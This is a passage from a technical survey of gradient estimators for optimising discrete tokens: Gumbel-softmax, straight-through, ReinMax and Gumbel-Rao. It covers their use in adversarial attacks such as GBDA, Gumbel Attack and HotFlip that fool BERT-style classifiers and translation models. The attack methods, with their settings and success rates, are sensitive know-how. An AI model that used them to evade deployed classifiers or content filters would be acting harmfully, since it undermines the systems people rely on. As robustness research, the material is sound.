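The network was not trained on such averages, however. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fed a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model mixtures of its own most likely next tokens, and compared its predictions with those it made from the top token alone and from the runner-up alone. Its predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the top token and often had almost nothing in common with those from the runner-up. When the researchers set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the first few layers carried traces of both tokens, but later layers increasingly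 reflected the one with more weight.

If evaluators behave in the same way, a mixture dominated by one token should score much like that token alone, so the score should change little when the search rounds the mixture to that token. But the derivative with respect to a token of small weight may be a poor guide to how the score would change if that token became dominant. Wu and colleagues studied models that generate text, and classifiers may respond to mixtures differently.

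### Choosing the temperature

With two tokens, Gumbel-softmax reduces to the mixture that REBAR uses, so the weight on token 1 is the sigmoid of (θ + log(u/(1 − u)))/λ. Differentiating the loss gives the estimate

2(x − 0.45) · x(1 − x)/λ.

At p = 0.5 and temperature 1, this estimate has a mean of 0.0167 and a standard deviation of 0.069. The true gradient is 0.025, so the estimate is a third too low on average. At temperature 0.1, the mean is about 0.0248, almost exact, but the standard deviation is 0.29. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the true gradient requires averaging about eight draws at temperature 1 and well over a hundred at temperature 0.1.

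The gradient's variance grows as the temperature falls because the softmax approaches a step function. At temperature 0.1, about 85% of draws put x within 0.05 of a real token, where the weight barely changes with θ. Most of the gradient comes from the remaining 15%, where the weight changes up to ten times as fast as at temperature 1. Dividing the temperature by four roughly doubles the standard deviation.

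Bias can matter more than the size of these errors suggests, because it can change where the search ends. The loss in the example can be rewritten as

(x − 0.45)² = 0.2025 + 0.1x − x(1 − x).

The first two terms form the straight line through the losses of the two real tokens. The last term lowers the loss only for mixtures of the two. If the temperature is 0.1 or lower, the average relaxed gradient points towards token 0 at every p, so the search ends at token 0. Above 0.1, the last term makes the search stop before it reaches token 0. At temperature 1 it stops at p ≈ 0.38, so 38% of the tokens sampled from the final distribution are the worse one.

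According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), the estimator is unbiased for the relaxed loss but biased for the real one. Part of the bias comes from the noise. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that the average of the random mixtures differs from the probabilities π that produced them. In the two-token example with p = 0.1 and temperature 1, the average weight on token 1 is 0.18. The error can also build up when a model's output becomes its next input. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), estimates at temperature 1 clustered tightly, but their average moved further from the true gradient the longer the simulation ran.

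The usual compromise is annealing, which starts with a high temperature for stable gradients and lowers it as the search goes on. Jang and colleagues lowered theirs to a minimum of 0.5 in one experiment and found that many schedules worked. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and saw no need for annealing. Neither result transfers easily to text, because their variables had at most ten possible values. Maddison and colleagues also give a cautious rule for n options: keeping the temperature at or below 1/(n − 1) ensures that the random weights never cluster around a mixture of all n options. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means 0.00002, which is far too low for usable gradients. In practice, the searcher has to find a temperature by experiment.

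Reducing the noise in the gradient estimate makes lower temperatures practical. Many different Gumbel draws lead to the same token, and *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) averages the softmax's derivative over several of these draws. This lowers the estimate's variance without changing its mean, and it still requires only one run of the evaluator because the evaluator receives the real token. According to Wang and Bui, the method takes about three times as long to run as comparable estimators.

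### Relaxations without noise

A simpler method is to drop the Gumbel noise and use the softmax probabilities as the weights. In the two-token example this makes x equal to p, and the derivative at p = 0.5 is 2 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is exact and has no variance. But the search moves to p = 0.45, where the relaxed loss is zero, and stays there. If it starts below 0.45, it moves away from the better token.

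Other methods adjust the weights directly. The valid weightings, which have no negative weights and sum to one, form the probability simplex. For three tokens, this is a triangle with the real tokens at its corners. An ordinary gradient step can move the weights outside the simplex. Projection returns them to the nearest point in it by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0). Unlike softmax, projection makes some weights exactly zero, so it discards most of the vocabulary.

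*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares a relaxed attack based on projection with a version that runs the classifier on each candidate edit. The relaxed attack was faster but succeeded less often, changed more characters and preserved meaning less well.

Exponentiated gradient descent keeps the weights inside the simplex by multiplying each one by exp(−step size × derivative) and rescaling the results to add up to one. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, used this update with a step size of 50 to steer translation and paraphrasing models towards text that a classifier rates as formal. At that step size, if two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their derivatives differ by 0.02, one step changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of e, giving 0.73 and 0.27.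 Kumar and colleagues found that convergence was slow when they fed the mixtures to the models, so they fed in the token with the largest weight and applied the gradient to the weights, a form of the straight-through estimator.

Another option is to add a penalty on mixtures. Entropy is a natural choice, since it is zero for a one-hot vector and largest when the weights are equal. Williams did the opposite, rewarding entropy to keep a search from settling too early. A similar penalty, c · x(1 − x), makes the two-token example easier to solve. With c = 1 it cancels the discount for mixtures exactly and leaves the straight line 0.2025 + 0.1x, which leads to token 0 from any starting point. With c = 0.8 the search stops at x = 0.25. With c = 1.2, a search that starts above x = 0.75 ends at token 1, because the penalty pushes it towards token 1 more strongly than the loss pulls it back. Only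 values of c from 0.9 to 1.1 always lead to token 0. A common precaution is to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it, which works much like lowering a temperature.

### The discretisation gap

The plain mixture in the two-token example reaches a loss of 0 at x = 0.45, but the best real token has a loss of 0.2025. This difference is the discretisation gap, the change in loss when an optimised mixture is turned back into real tokens. Rounding to the token with the larger weight gives the better token here only because the parabola is symmetrical, and with an asymmetrical loss it can give the worse one.

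In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze measured the effect in feature visualisation, which looks for the input that most strongly activates one neuron of a network. Their network was trained on image captions, with one part predicting the next word and another predicting what the picture shows. They searched for the best five-word input for each of 160 randomly chosen output neurons, rounded the result to real words, and compared its activation with that of the best five-word sequence in the captions. Optimising the embeddings, unrestricted weights or plain softmax weights did worse than searching the captions, while Gumbel-softmax with a slowly falling temperature did better.

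For one neuron that responds to food, the best sequence in the captions reached an activation of 48.4, while the optimised sequence, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5. The search also found behaviour that was not apparent from the captions. The optimised text for a neuron for the word "race" combined horses with motorcycles, whereas the captions had suggested that the neuron responded to horse racing.

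Noise probably helps because it penalises solutions that depend on exact proportions. A plain softmax can hold x at 0.45 indefinitely, but Gumbel noise changes the weights at every step and, at a low temperature, puts them close to one corner or another. The average loss can then be low only if the corners have low losses.

Whichever relaxation the search uses, it can draw real texts from the final distribution and test each one on the evaluator. Suppose that at some position the token that fools the evaluator has a probability of 40% and a useless one has 60%. Rounding to the most likely token fails every time, but ten samples have a 99.4% chance of including the right one. The test uses the real loss, so its results are free of errors caused by mixtures. It can only choose among texts that the distribution produces, so more samples help little if the relaxed search has gone to the wrong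 region.

### GBDA, step by step

Guo and colleagues combined these ideas in their Gradient-based Distributional Attack, or GBDA, which has six steps:

1. Set every entry of the parameter matrix θ to 0, except that the original token at each position gets 12 or 15. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a starting probability of 76% or 98%.
2. Draw ten Gumbel-softmax samples of the whole text. Each sample has a mixture of tokens at every position.
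3. Multiply the mixtures by the embedding matrices of three models: the classifier, a language model and a model that measures similarity of meaning.
4. Add up the margin loss and the penalties for improbable text and changed meaning.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to θ, take a step, and return to step 2, for 100 steps in total.
6. Draw up to 100 real texts from the final distribution and stop at the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

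Guo and colleagues ran the attack on a version of the language model BERT trained to classify texts, using 1,000 test texts for each task. This cut the model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News (news stories sorted by topic), from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews, and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews. The attack took about 20 seconds per text.

BERT-Attack, the earlier attack that left 10.6% accuracy on AG News, uses only the classifier's numerical scores, whereas GBDA uses the classifier's weights and runs about a thousand mixtures forwards and backwards through it for each text. For the restricted version of GBDA, which needs only labels from BERT, Guo and colleagues optimised θ on a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. The table gives the results on AG News, with a similarity score that is 1 for identical meanings.

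| Attack | Access to BERT | Accuracy left | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, direct | weights | 2.5% | not comparable | 0.82 |
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | labels | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

Without BERT's weights, GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.8. This version still did well for an attack that has access only to labels, although it needs a substitute classifier and training data for the same task.

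Some of these successes may not be classifier errors. In one example, GBDA changed "PC Market" to "PC Index" and "personal computers" to "personal consumers", and the classifier's label changed from science to business. A human reader might well agree with the new label. The similarity score doesn't rule this out, because a single word can change a text's topic while preserving most of its meaning.

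GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them, because θ has exactly one row per position. The matrix is also very large, given that most successful attacks change only a few tokens. For a 200-token text with GPT-2's vocabulary, it has about ten million adjustable numbers.

*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to make translations worse. Its attack draws 100 texts from each final distribution and keeps the one that does the most damage. On English-to-French translation, 72% of these attacks at least halved the standard quality score, compared with 36% for an attack that swaps important tokens for their nearest neighbours. Generating the 100 samples took longer than the optimisation, at 4.8 seconds per sentence compared with 2.9.

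### What readability costs

Without a penalty for improbable text, GBDA produced strings such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations", but with the penalty its replacements were whole words that fitted the grammar. The penalty uses a language model, which normally scores a text by the probability of each token given the ones before it. For mixtures, Guo and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all the tokens at each position, using the mixture weights. This equals the ordinary score when the weights are one-hot.

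The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, which relies on a language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its context. It matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the edited text and averages the similarities, giving rare words more influence. When Guo and colleagues reduced the weight of this penalty, the edits became more aggressive and fooled other classifiers in fewer queries. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off with translation models. Reported success rates therefore depend on how much change the researchers allowed, so rates obtained under different penalties are hard to compare.

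Choosing the weights is hard because the penalties have different scales, and the search may lower one while leaving another high. Kumar and colleagues instead set a limit on each penalty and let the algorithm adjust the weights, raising a penalty's weight while the text exceeds its limit. In early experiments, the search met the limits quickly but produced sentences that didn't read well. It was exploiting the classifier's errors, although Kumar and colleagues hadn't intended to attack the classifier. They dealt with this by starting with very loose limits, so that the search found fluent text first, and tightening them between steps 40 and 80 of 100.

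With this schedule, keeping the text readable and preserving its meaning reduces quality only slightly. When Kumar and colleagues rewrote informal sentences with only a formality constraint, a separate classifier rated 93% of the results as formal, compared with 78% for the unmodified model. Similarity to the original fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Adding constraints on meaning raised similarity to 0.71 and left 92% of the results formal. The method took 90 minutes to process about 1,200 sentences, compared with two to five minutes for ordinary decoding.

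### Why the models must share a vocabulary

All the models in a relaxed search take the same matrix of weights as input, so each column must stand for the same token in every model. Two models with different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, may even split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Real text can be joined into a string and split again for the second model, but a mixture doesn't correspond to any string, and the splitting has no derivative.

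Researchers therefore build penalty models to fit the evaluator. Guo and colleagues trained a new language model on Wikipedia articles with BERT's tokeniser, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues did the same for their translation models. Kumar and colleagues gave their formality classifier a new embedding table to match the translator. These custom models take extra work, and a small one may measure fluency less accurately than the best model. Score-function methods avoid the problem because every model receives ordinary text.

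Even with a single model, the tokeniser may not recover the tokens that GBDA chose. GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which join to make "juicy", but the tokeniser would split that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They measured all their results after tokenising the text again.

### Training a network to place the edits

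GBDA optimises from scratch for each text. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead uses Gumbel-softmax to train networks that can attack any text in one pass. One network gives each position a probability of being worth changing. To select k positions, it draws k Gumbel-softmax samples over the positions and takes each position's largest weight. A second network then gives probabilities over replacement words. In the experiments on word-based classifiers, the replacements came from the 500 most frequent words. During training, the classifier receives a weighted average of the replacements' embeddings, so gradients reach both networks.

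Yang and colleagues compared this Gumbel Attack with their Greedy Attack, which tests the effect of blanking out each word and then tries all 500 replacements at the most important positions. Changing two words in a 326-word film review this way takes about 1,300 classifier runs. The Gumbel Attack needs none once trained, and it was the fastest method in the study even with its training time included, but it was much weaker. With two words changed per film review, it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 25%, compared with 75% for the Greedy Attack.

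The relaxation's noise also complicated training on film reviews, where the Gumbel gradient for the second network varied so much that Yang and colleagues first trained that network on exact scores for 1,000 reviews. The Gumbel Attack's edits fooled differently built film-review classifiers about as often as the original, while the Greedy Attack's edits lost some of their effect. For successfully attacked film reviews, human accuracy fell by 7.5% with the Gumbel Attack and 10.5% with the Greedy Attack, so most of these edits exposed real classifier errors.

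### A diffusion-based alternative

Gumbel noise followed by a softmax isn't the only smooth route from noise to tokens. Gourevitch and colleagues proposed one in 2026 based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in stages. Image generators need a trained network to estimate what lies beneath the noise. For tokens with known probabilities, an exact formula does the job. If x is the noisy vector at some position, α the strength of the signal in it and σ the strength of the noise, the probabilities of the tokens beneath are

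softmax(θ + αx/σ²).

The method, REDGE, starts from pure noise, computes these probabilities, moves part of the way towards the mixture they define, and repeats with less noise. Every stage is smooth, so the derivative passes through all of them. The noise level before the last stage acts as the temperature. Gourevitch and colleagues prove that the derivative vanishes as this level approaches zero, so REDGE changes the trade-off between bias and variance but doesn't remove it. They recommend three to five stages and a last noise level between 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale where 1 is pure noise.

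In their tests, steering a poorly trained Sudoku model with REDGE raised the share of puzzles it solved from about 1% to 89%. The best competing estimators reached the mid-80s. When the researchers discarded the model and optimised the digits directly, which is closer to a search for a single text, REDGE and Gumbel-softmax both did worse than estimators that solved more than 90%. They also optimised images of 576 tokens, with a vocabulary of 16,384, against a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. REDGE beat Gumbel-softmax but only equalled the much simpler straight-through estimator, which is REDGE with a single stage.

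## When does the straight-through estimator point the wrong way?

The straight-through estimator runs the evaluator on real tokens but computes the gradient as though they were mixtures of tokens. Every loss it uses is therefore the loss of an actual text, whereas a relaxation minimises the loss of mixtures that don't correspond to any text. The straight-through estimator's error is in the gradient instead, and it can be large enough to reverse the direction of the search.

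### One pass forwards, another backwards

For a single position, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the probabilities π = softmax(θ) and draw a token. Let D be its one-hot vector.
2. Run the evaluator on D, then run a backward pass to get g, the derivative of the loss with respect to every token's weight, measured at D.
3. Multiply g by the derivative of π with respect to θ, as if the evaluator had received π instead of D.

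With softmax probabilities, the estimate for token j is

πⱼ · (gⱼ − Σₖ πₖgₖ).

The exact gradient has the same form as the estimate, πⱼ · (Fⱼ − F), but uses average losses in place of derivatives. The estimator therefore predicts the effect of switching completely to token j from the effect of mixing in a small amount of it.

In code, the method takes one extra line:

x = D + π − stop_gradient(π)

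The function stop_gradient (called "detach" in the PyTorch library) returns its input unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. The two copies of π cancel, so the evaluator receives exactly D. The derivative of x with respect to θ is the derivative of the π outside stop_gradient. According to *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023), the estimator is called "straight-through" because the gradient passes straight through the token selection as if that step weren't there. Gourevitch and colleagues trace the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures on networks with hard thresholds.

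*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes a more general method, in which the forward pass can pick the most likely token instead of sampling one, and the backward pass can use any smooth function of θ. Kumar and colleagues picked the most likely token when they steered translations. The analysis below applies to the version that samples tokens.

The most popular variant is straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues introduced along with the relaxation. It draws the token by adding Gumbel noise and reuses the same noise in the backward pass. If m is the Gumbel-softmax mixture at temperature λ, then D is the token with the largest weight in m, and the estimate for token j is

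mⱼ · (gⱼ − Σₖ mₖgₖ) / λ.

Jang and colleagues made the change because π is the same whichever token is drawn, so the forward and backward passes can disagree, which raises the variance. The mixture m is at least weighted towards the token that the evaluator received. The image-generator study *Soft-Di[M]O* proves that the remaining bias grows with the distance between the real token's embedding and the mixture's embedding. Nel's GRADE-STE uses the same technique to train a text generator.

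### The estimator on two tokens

In the two-token example, the slope of the loss is 2(x − 0.45), which is 1.1 at token 1 and −0.9 at token 0. The estimator multiplies whichever slope it draws by p(1 − p), so its average is

p(1 − p) · [1.1p − 0.9(1 − p)] = 2p(1 − p)(p − 0.45).

The true gradient is 0.1 · p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the true gradient and the average straight-through estimate are both 0.025. At p = 0.2, the true gradient is +0.016 but the average estimate is −0.08, which has the wrong sign and five times the magnitude.

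Descent raises p whenever it is below 0.45 and lowers it whenever it is above, so the search settles at 0.45 and never reaches a distribution that always picks the better token. A search that starts at p = 0.5 lowers the expected loss from 0.2525 to 0.2475, a tenth of the available improvement. In a text with 20 such positions, about one in 160,000 draws from the final distribution would have the better token at every position.

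The noise-free softmax relaxation stops at the same place. For a quadratic loss, the average of the slopes at the two tokens equals the slope at their average, so both methods follow the same path. But the relaxation's loss is zero when it stops, which looks like success, while the straight-through search measures losses on actual tokens, and these average 0.2475.

In this example the straight-through estimator has higher variance than REINFORCE, although Wang and Bui describe straight-through estimators as having lower variance. At p = 0.5 the two possible estimates are 0.275 and −0.225. Their standard deviation is 0.25, which is twice that of REINFORCE without a baseline and ten times the gradient. The estimates differ this much because the slopes at the two tokens are steep and opposite in sign, even though the losses are nearly equal.

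### A straight line from each token

The bias has a simple source, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, worked out for any number of tokens. For one position, the exact gradient is Σᵢ f(i) · ∇πᵢ. As with any baseline, subtracting the mean loss from every f(i) changes nothing. The mean loss is Σⱼ πⱼ f(j), so

∇F = Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ · [f(i) − f(j)] · ∇πᵢ.

The bracket is the change in loss from swapping token j for token i. Now replace it with a straight-line prediction made from token j. Let g(j) be the derivative measured at token j, and let eᵢ and eⱼ be the two one-hot vectors:

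f(i) − f(j) ≈ g(j) · (eᵢ − eⱼ).

Substituting this into the sum makes the eⱼ terms vanish, because the gradients of the probabilities sum to zero. The eᵢ terms add up to the derivative of π. The sum is then the average of g times the derivative of π, which is the average of the straight-through estimator. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) had already justified the estimator by a similar linearisation for networks of binary variables.

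The estimator is therefore unbiased if the loss is linear in each position's one-hot vector when the other positions are held fixed. The loss can still include interactions between positions, such as a term that multiplies the weight on "not" at one position by the weight on "good" at the next. The bias comes entirely from curvature along the line between two tokens at the same position.

With enough curvature, the estimate can be wrong everywhere. Consider the loss

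f(x) = −0.1x + 0.9x² − 0.6x³.

In a two-token example, token 0 has a loss of 0 and token 1 has a loss of 0.2, so token 0 is better. But the slope is −0.1 at both tokens, because the loss falls slightly near each end and rises in between as the input moves from token 0 to token 1. The straight-through estimate is −0.1 · p(1 − p) on every draw, while the true gradient is +0.2 · p(1 − p). The estimate has no variance, and it leads the search to the worse token from every starting point. With two tokens, the estimator points the wrong way on average when the probability-weighted average of the slopes at the tokens has the opposite sign to token 1's loss minus token 0's loss.

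### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to predict each swap from the slopes at both tokens:

f(i) − f(j) ≈ ½ · [g(i) + g(j)] · (eᵢ − eⱼ).

They took this formula from Heun's method for solving differential equations, and Wang and Bui point out that it is the trapezium rule. The change in loss is the area under the graph of the slope between the two tokens. The straight-through estimator approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end. The new formula joins the slopes at both ends with a straight line, which amounts to using their average. This is exact if the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for any quadratic loss. In the two-token example, the average of −0.9 and 1.1 is 0.1, which is the true difference in loss.

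The formula appears to need two runs of the evaluator, but each token takes its turn at both ends of the line as the draws accumulate. One forward and one backward pass per draw are enough. The resulting estimator is called ReinMax. In the compact form that Gourevitch and colleagues derive, its estimate for token j is

½ · πⱼ · (gⱼ − ḡ) + ½ · (Dⱼ − πⱼ) · (g_D − ḡ),

where ḡ = Σₖ πₖgₖ and g_D is the entry of g for the token drawn. The first term is half the straight-through estimate. The second is half a score-function estimate, since Dⱼ − πⱼ is the derivative of the drawn token's log-probability. The quantity g_D − ḡ, a linear guess at how the drawn token compares with the average, takes the place of the loss minus a baseline.

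In the two-token example, ReinMax returns 0.55(1 − p) for token 1 and −0.45p for token 0. The average is

p · 0.55(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 0.45p = 0.1 · p(1 − p),

which is the true gradient at every p. The cost is extra noise. At p = 0.2 the estimate is 0.44 for one draw in five and −0.09 for the rest, so four steps in five go the wrong way and the fifth more than makes up for them. The standard deviation is 0.21, compared with 0.13 for straight-through. REINFORCE with the mean loss as its baseline is also unbiased here, and its standard deviation is only 0.024.

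Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on 128 copies of the two-token problem, averaging 256 draws per step. ReinMax came close to the best possible loss and straight-through did not, as the calculation predicts. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax ended near ReinMax but took longer. They also replaced the square with a cube and with a power of 1.5, for which ReinMax is no longer exact. ReinMax estimates the difference in loss as 0.15 with the cube (the true value is 0.075) and as 0.053 with the power of 1.5 (the true value is 0.106). Both estimates have the right sign, and the search still ended close to the optimum. However, ReinMax fails on the cubic loss with a slope of −0.1 at both ends, because the average of the two slopes is also −0.1.

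More accurate rules for the area need information that is hard to get. Simpson's rule uses the slope halfway between two tokens, which requires running the evaluator on an equal mixture of the two. Fitting a cubic curve to the ends requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large network. Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two ends unequally, but equal weights worked best.

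### Gumbel-Rao: averaging over the noise

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax can also reach the right answer in the two-token example if the temperature is low. At temperature 1, the search settles at p ≈ 0.43, barely better than plain straight-through. As the temperature falls, the derivative of the mixture concentrates around the boundary between the tokens, and draws from each side contribute equally. The average estimate then approaches the value given by the trapezium rule. Below a temperature of about 0.07, the search goes to token 0 from any starting point. But the estimate's standard deviation at p = 0.5 rises from 0.18 at temperature 1 to 0.65 at temperature 0.1, and it keeps growing as the temperature falls further.

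Gumbel-Rao avoids much of this noise by averaging the softmax's derivative over Gumbel draws that lead to the same token. In *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, Paulus, Maddison and Krause draw the token first and then sample Gumbel noise consistent with it.

Consistent noise is easy to sample using the waiting times behind the Gumbel-max trick, where the token with the shortest time wins. This shortest time, T, has the same distribution whichever token wins. Every other token's time must be at least T, and because these waiting times are memoryless, the time for each losing token j is T plus a fresh waiting time divided by πⱼ. Taking minus the logarithm of every time, including T, gives the noisy values for the softmax.

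Full averaging lowers the variance without changing the bias, so it lowers the mean squared error. In the two-token example at p = 0.5 and temperature 0.1, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the estimate for each token becomes identical to ReinMax's, even though the two methods start from different ideas.

Paulus and colleagues tested the method on ListOps, a collection of nested arithmetic expressions in which the model has to choose how to group the symbols before it computes the answer. For expressions of up to ten symbols at temperature 0.01, straight-through Gumbel-softmax gave 38.8% accuracy, and averaging over ten noise samples raised this to 66.4%. At temperature 1, the two differed by less than a percentage point. Using 1,000 samples instead of ten made little difference, because averaging over the noise can't remove the variance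 that comes from which token the draw selects.

The two families also need different temperature settings. A low temperature reduces bias in the Gumbel versions, which worked best at or below 1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In plain straight-through and ReinMax, which worked best at or above 1, the temperature affects only the softmax in the backward pass, where a higher value smooths the estimate but makes it somewhat less accurate. Switching estimators without retuning the temperature may therefore give a misleading comparison.

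### Reducing ReinMax's noise

In 2026, Wang and Bui tried to reduce ReinMax's variance while keeping its bias small. They first measured the estimators' noise on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few variables and then reconstructs it. Theirs encoded handwritten digits as four discrete variables with eight possible values each. Over 1,024 draws with the network's weights fixed, the standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through.

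To find the cause, they rewrote ReinMax as a combination of two straight-through estimates:

2 × (estimate with probabilities (π + D)/2) − ½ × (estimate with probabilities π).

The probabilities in the first term jump towards the drawn token. When Wang and Bui replaced the drawn token in that average with the most likely one, the standard deviation fell to 2.873, which confirmed the diagnosis. However, this change added too much bias to be useful in practice.

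Their two new estimators, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, keep the drawn token. ReinMax-Rao replaces the first straight-through estimate with a Gumbel-Rao estimate at the same probabilities. ReinMax-CV keeps the original straight-through estimate and adds a control variate, which is the difference between a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate and its Gumbel-Rao average. In theory this difference has a mean of zero, so it adds no bias.

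In Wang and Bui's comparison with the exact gradient, ReinMax had the lowest bias and the highest variance of the three related methods. ReinMax-Rao had the lowest variance and the highest bias, but was still closer to the true direction than the older estimators. ReinMax-CV was between the two on both measures. Its bias should have been the same as ReinMax's, and Wang and Bui attribute the difference to a simplification in the standard Gumbel-Rao code.

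The table gives the training loss for three sizes of autoencoder. Lower is better.

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 values each | 12 variables, 16 values each | 8 variables, 64 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 136.4 | 113.3 | 114.0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 127.6 | 100.4 | 103.9 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 125.7 | 109.7 | 112.5 |
| ReinMax | 125.1 | 98.0 | 101.1 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.3 | 97.6 | 100.2 |
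| ReinMax-CV | 124.9 | 98.2 | 100.7 |

Plain straight-through came last in every column despite its low variance, so its bias hurt performance here. ReinMax-Rao did best in the two columns with more values per variable, and Wang and Bui take this as a sign that low variance matters more as the number of values grows. But ReinMax-Rao beat ReinMax by less than one point, while both beat straight-through by more than ten.

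Gumbel-Rao's results suggest that an estimator shouldn't be judged by its error alone. Gumbel-Rao's mean squared error is never higher than that of straight-through Gumbel-softmax at the same temperature, yet it trained a clearly worse autoencoder than straight-through Gumbel-softmax did with 64 values per variable. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern. In Paulus and colleagues' own autoencoder experiments, which went up to 16 values, Gumbel-Rao did slightly better.

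The choice of estimator mattered much less on ListOps, the benchmark closest to text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy ranged from 66.3% for straight-through to 68.1% for ReinMax, and the standard deviation between runs reached 2.5 points.

### From eight options to fifty thousand

The bias formulas hold for any vocabulary size, but the balance between bias and variance changes. Straight-through's advantage grows with the vocabulary, because one backward pass gives a derivative for every token and the estimate uses them all. ReinMax's second term, by contrast, mostly adjusts the sampled token.

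Suppose K tokens are equally likely and their derivatives have a standard deviation of s. Each entry of the straight-through estimate carries a factor of 1/K, so the whole vector has a length of roughly s/√K. ReinMax's second term has a length of about s/2, which is ½√K times as large. This ratio is 1.4 for eight tokens and about 110 for 50,000. Most of the extra length is noise that has to cancel over many draws. The problem is milder when the search starts from an existing text and the original token has most of the probability.

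Gourevitch and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Their Sudoku reward squares the error in how often each of the nine digits appears in a row, column or block, so it is quadratic and ReinMax is exact on average. When they used the reward to guide a poorly trained Sudoku model, plain straight-through did substantially worse than the best of the other estimators. In their caption-matching test, where each image token had 16,384 options, ReinMax instead fell far behind straight-through. The two tasks differ in more than vocabulary size, so the experiments can't isolate the cause, but they show that ReinMax's success on small autoencoders doesn't always carry over to other tasks.

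Gumbel-Rao also needs more computation and memory, in proportion to the vocabulary size times the number of noise samples. For 20 positions, 50,000 tokens and 1,000 samples, it processes a billion numbers per step, or about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Ten samples need only 40 megabytes, which is small compared with the requirements of running a large evaluator.

Curvature is harder to deal with. Straight-through is a first-order estimator and ReinMax is second-order, which means that ReinMax's error shrinks faster as the step gets shorter. But the step from one token to another is never short, because any two one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, and the higher-order terms need not be small. ReinMax may therefore be no more accurate than straight-through on an evaluator whose slope changes several times between two tokens.

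Suppose the loss is the probability that a confident classifier gives the correct label, and that it follows the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))) as x goes from token 0 to token 1. The loss rises from almost 0 to almost 1, with nearly all of the change in the middle. At the tokens, the slope is only 0.0009, so straight-through and ReinMax both underestimate the difference in loss by a factor of about 1,100. Their estimates have the correct direction but are so small that any penalty for unnatural text would outweigh them.

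This problem disappears if the loss uses the logit, 20(x − 0.5), instead of the probability. The logit is linear in x, so the straight-through estimator is exact. Guo and colleagues' margin loss uses logits, so it avoids this flattening until the attack succeeds. But a real network's logits are also curved functions of its input, so changing the loss removes only the curvature that the final sigmoid or softmax adds.

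## How far can a gradient guide single-token swaps?

The straight-through estimator and its relatives use gradients to shift probabilities a little at a time. Another family of methods keeps one text and changes a single token per step, using the gradient only to pick out promising swaps from the million or so possible. The text always consists of real tokens, so there is no discretisation gap, and the search can check any swap by running the evaluator on the edited text.

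### The coordinate gradient

Suppose that a position holds a token with embedding e, and that the search is considering a replacement with embedding e′. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, measured at e. The estimated change in loss is

g · (e′ − e),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It follows the slope at the old token in a straight line to the new one, so it is accurate if the loss is nearly linear between the two.

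One backward pass gives the gradient g at every position. Since g doesn't depend on the replacement token, multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives g · e′ for all 50,000 tokens at once. These products are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of the one-hot vector, so the estimated change in loss from a swap is the new token's derivative minus the old token's. For a 20-token text with 768 numbers per embedding, estimating all million swaps takes about 768 million multiplications, less than running the small GPT-2 once on the text.

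The straight-through estimator makes the same linear predictions but averages them over many draws, whereas a swap search selects the most extreme ones. The lowest of a million estimates probably ranks first partly because a large error made it too low, so the top-ranked swap will usually lower the loss by less than predicted.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this estimate in HotFlip, mainly to fool classifiers that read text character by character. Each token is then a single character, and a "flip" replaces one character with another. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips that shifts the rest of the word by one place. A long series would get a large estimate simply because it changes more characters, so the method divides the estimate by the length of the combined change vector, which is √(2N) for N flips.

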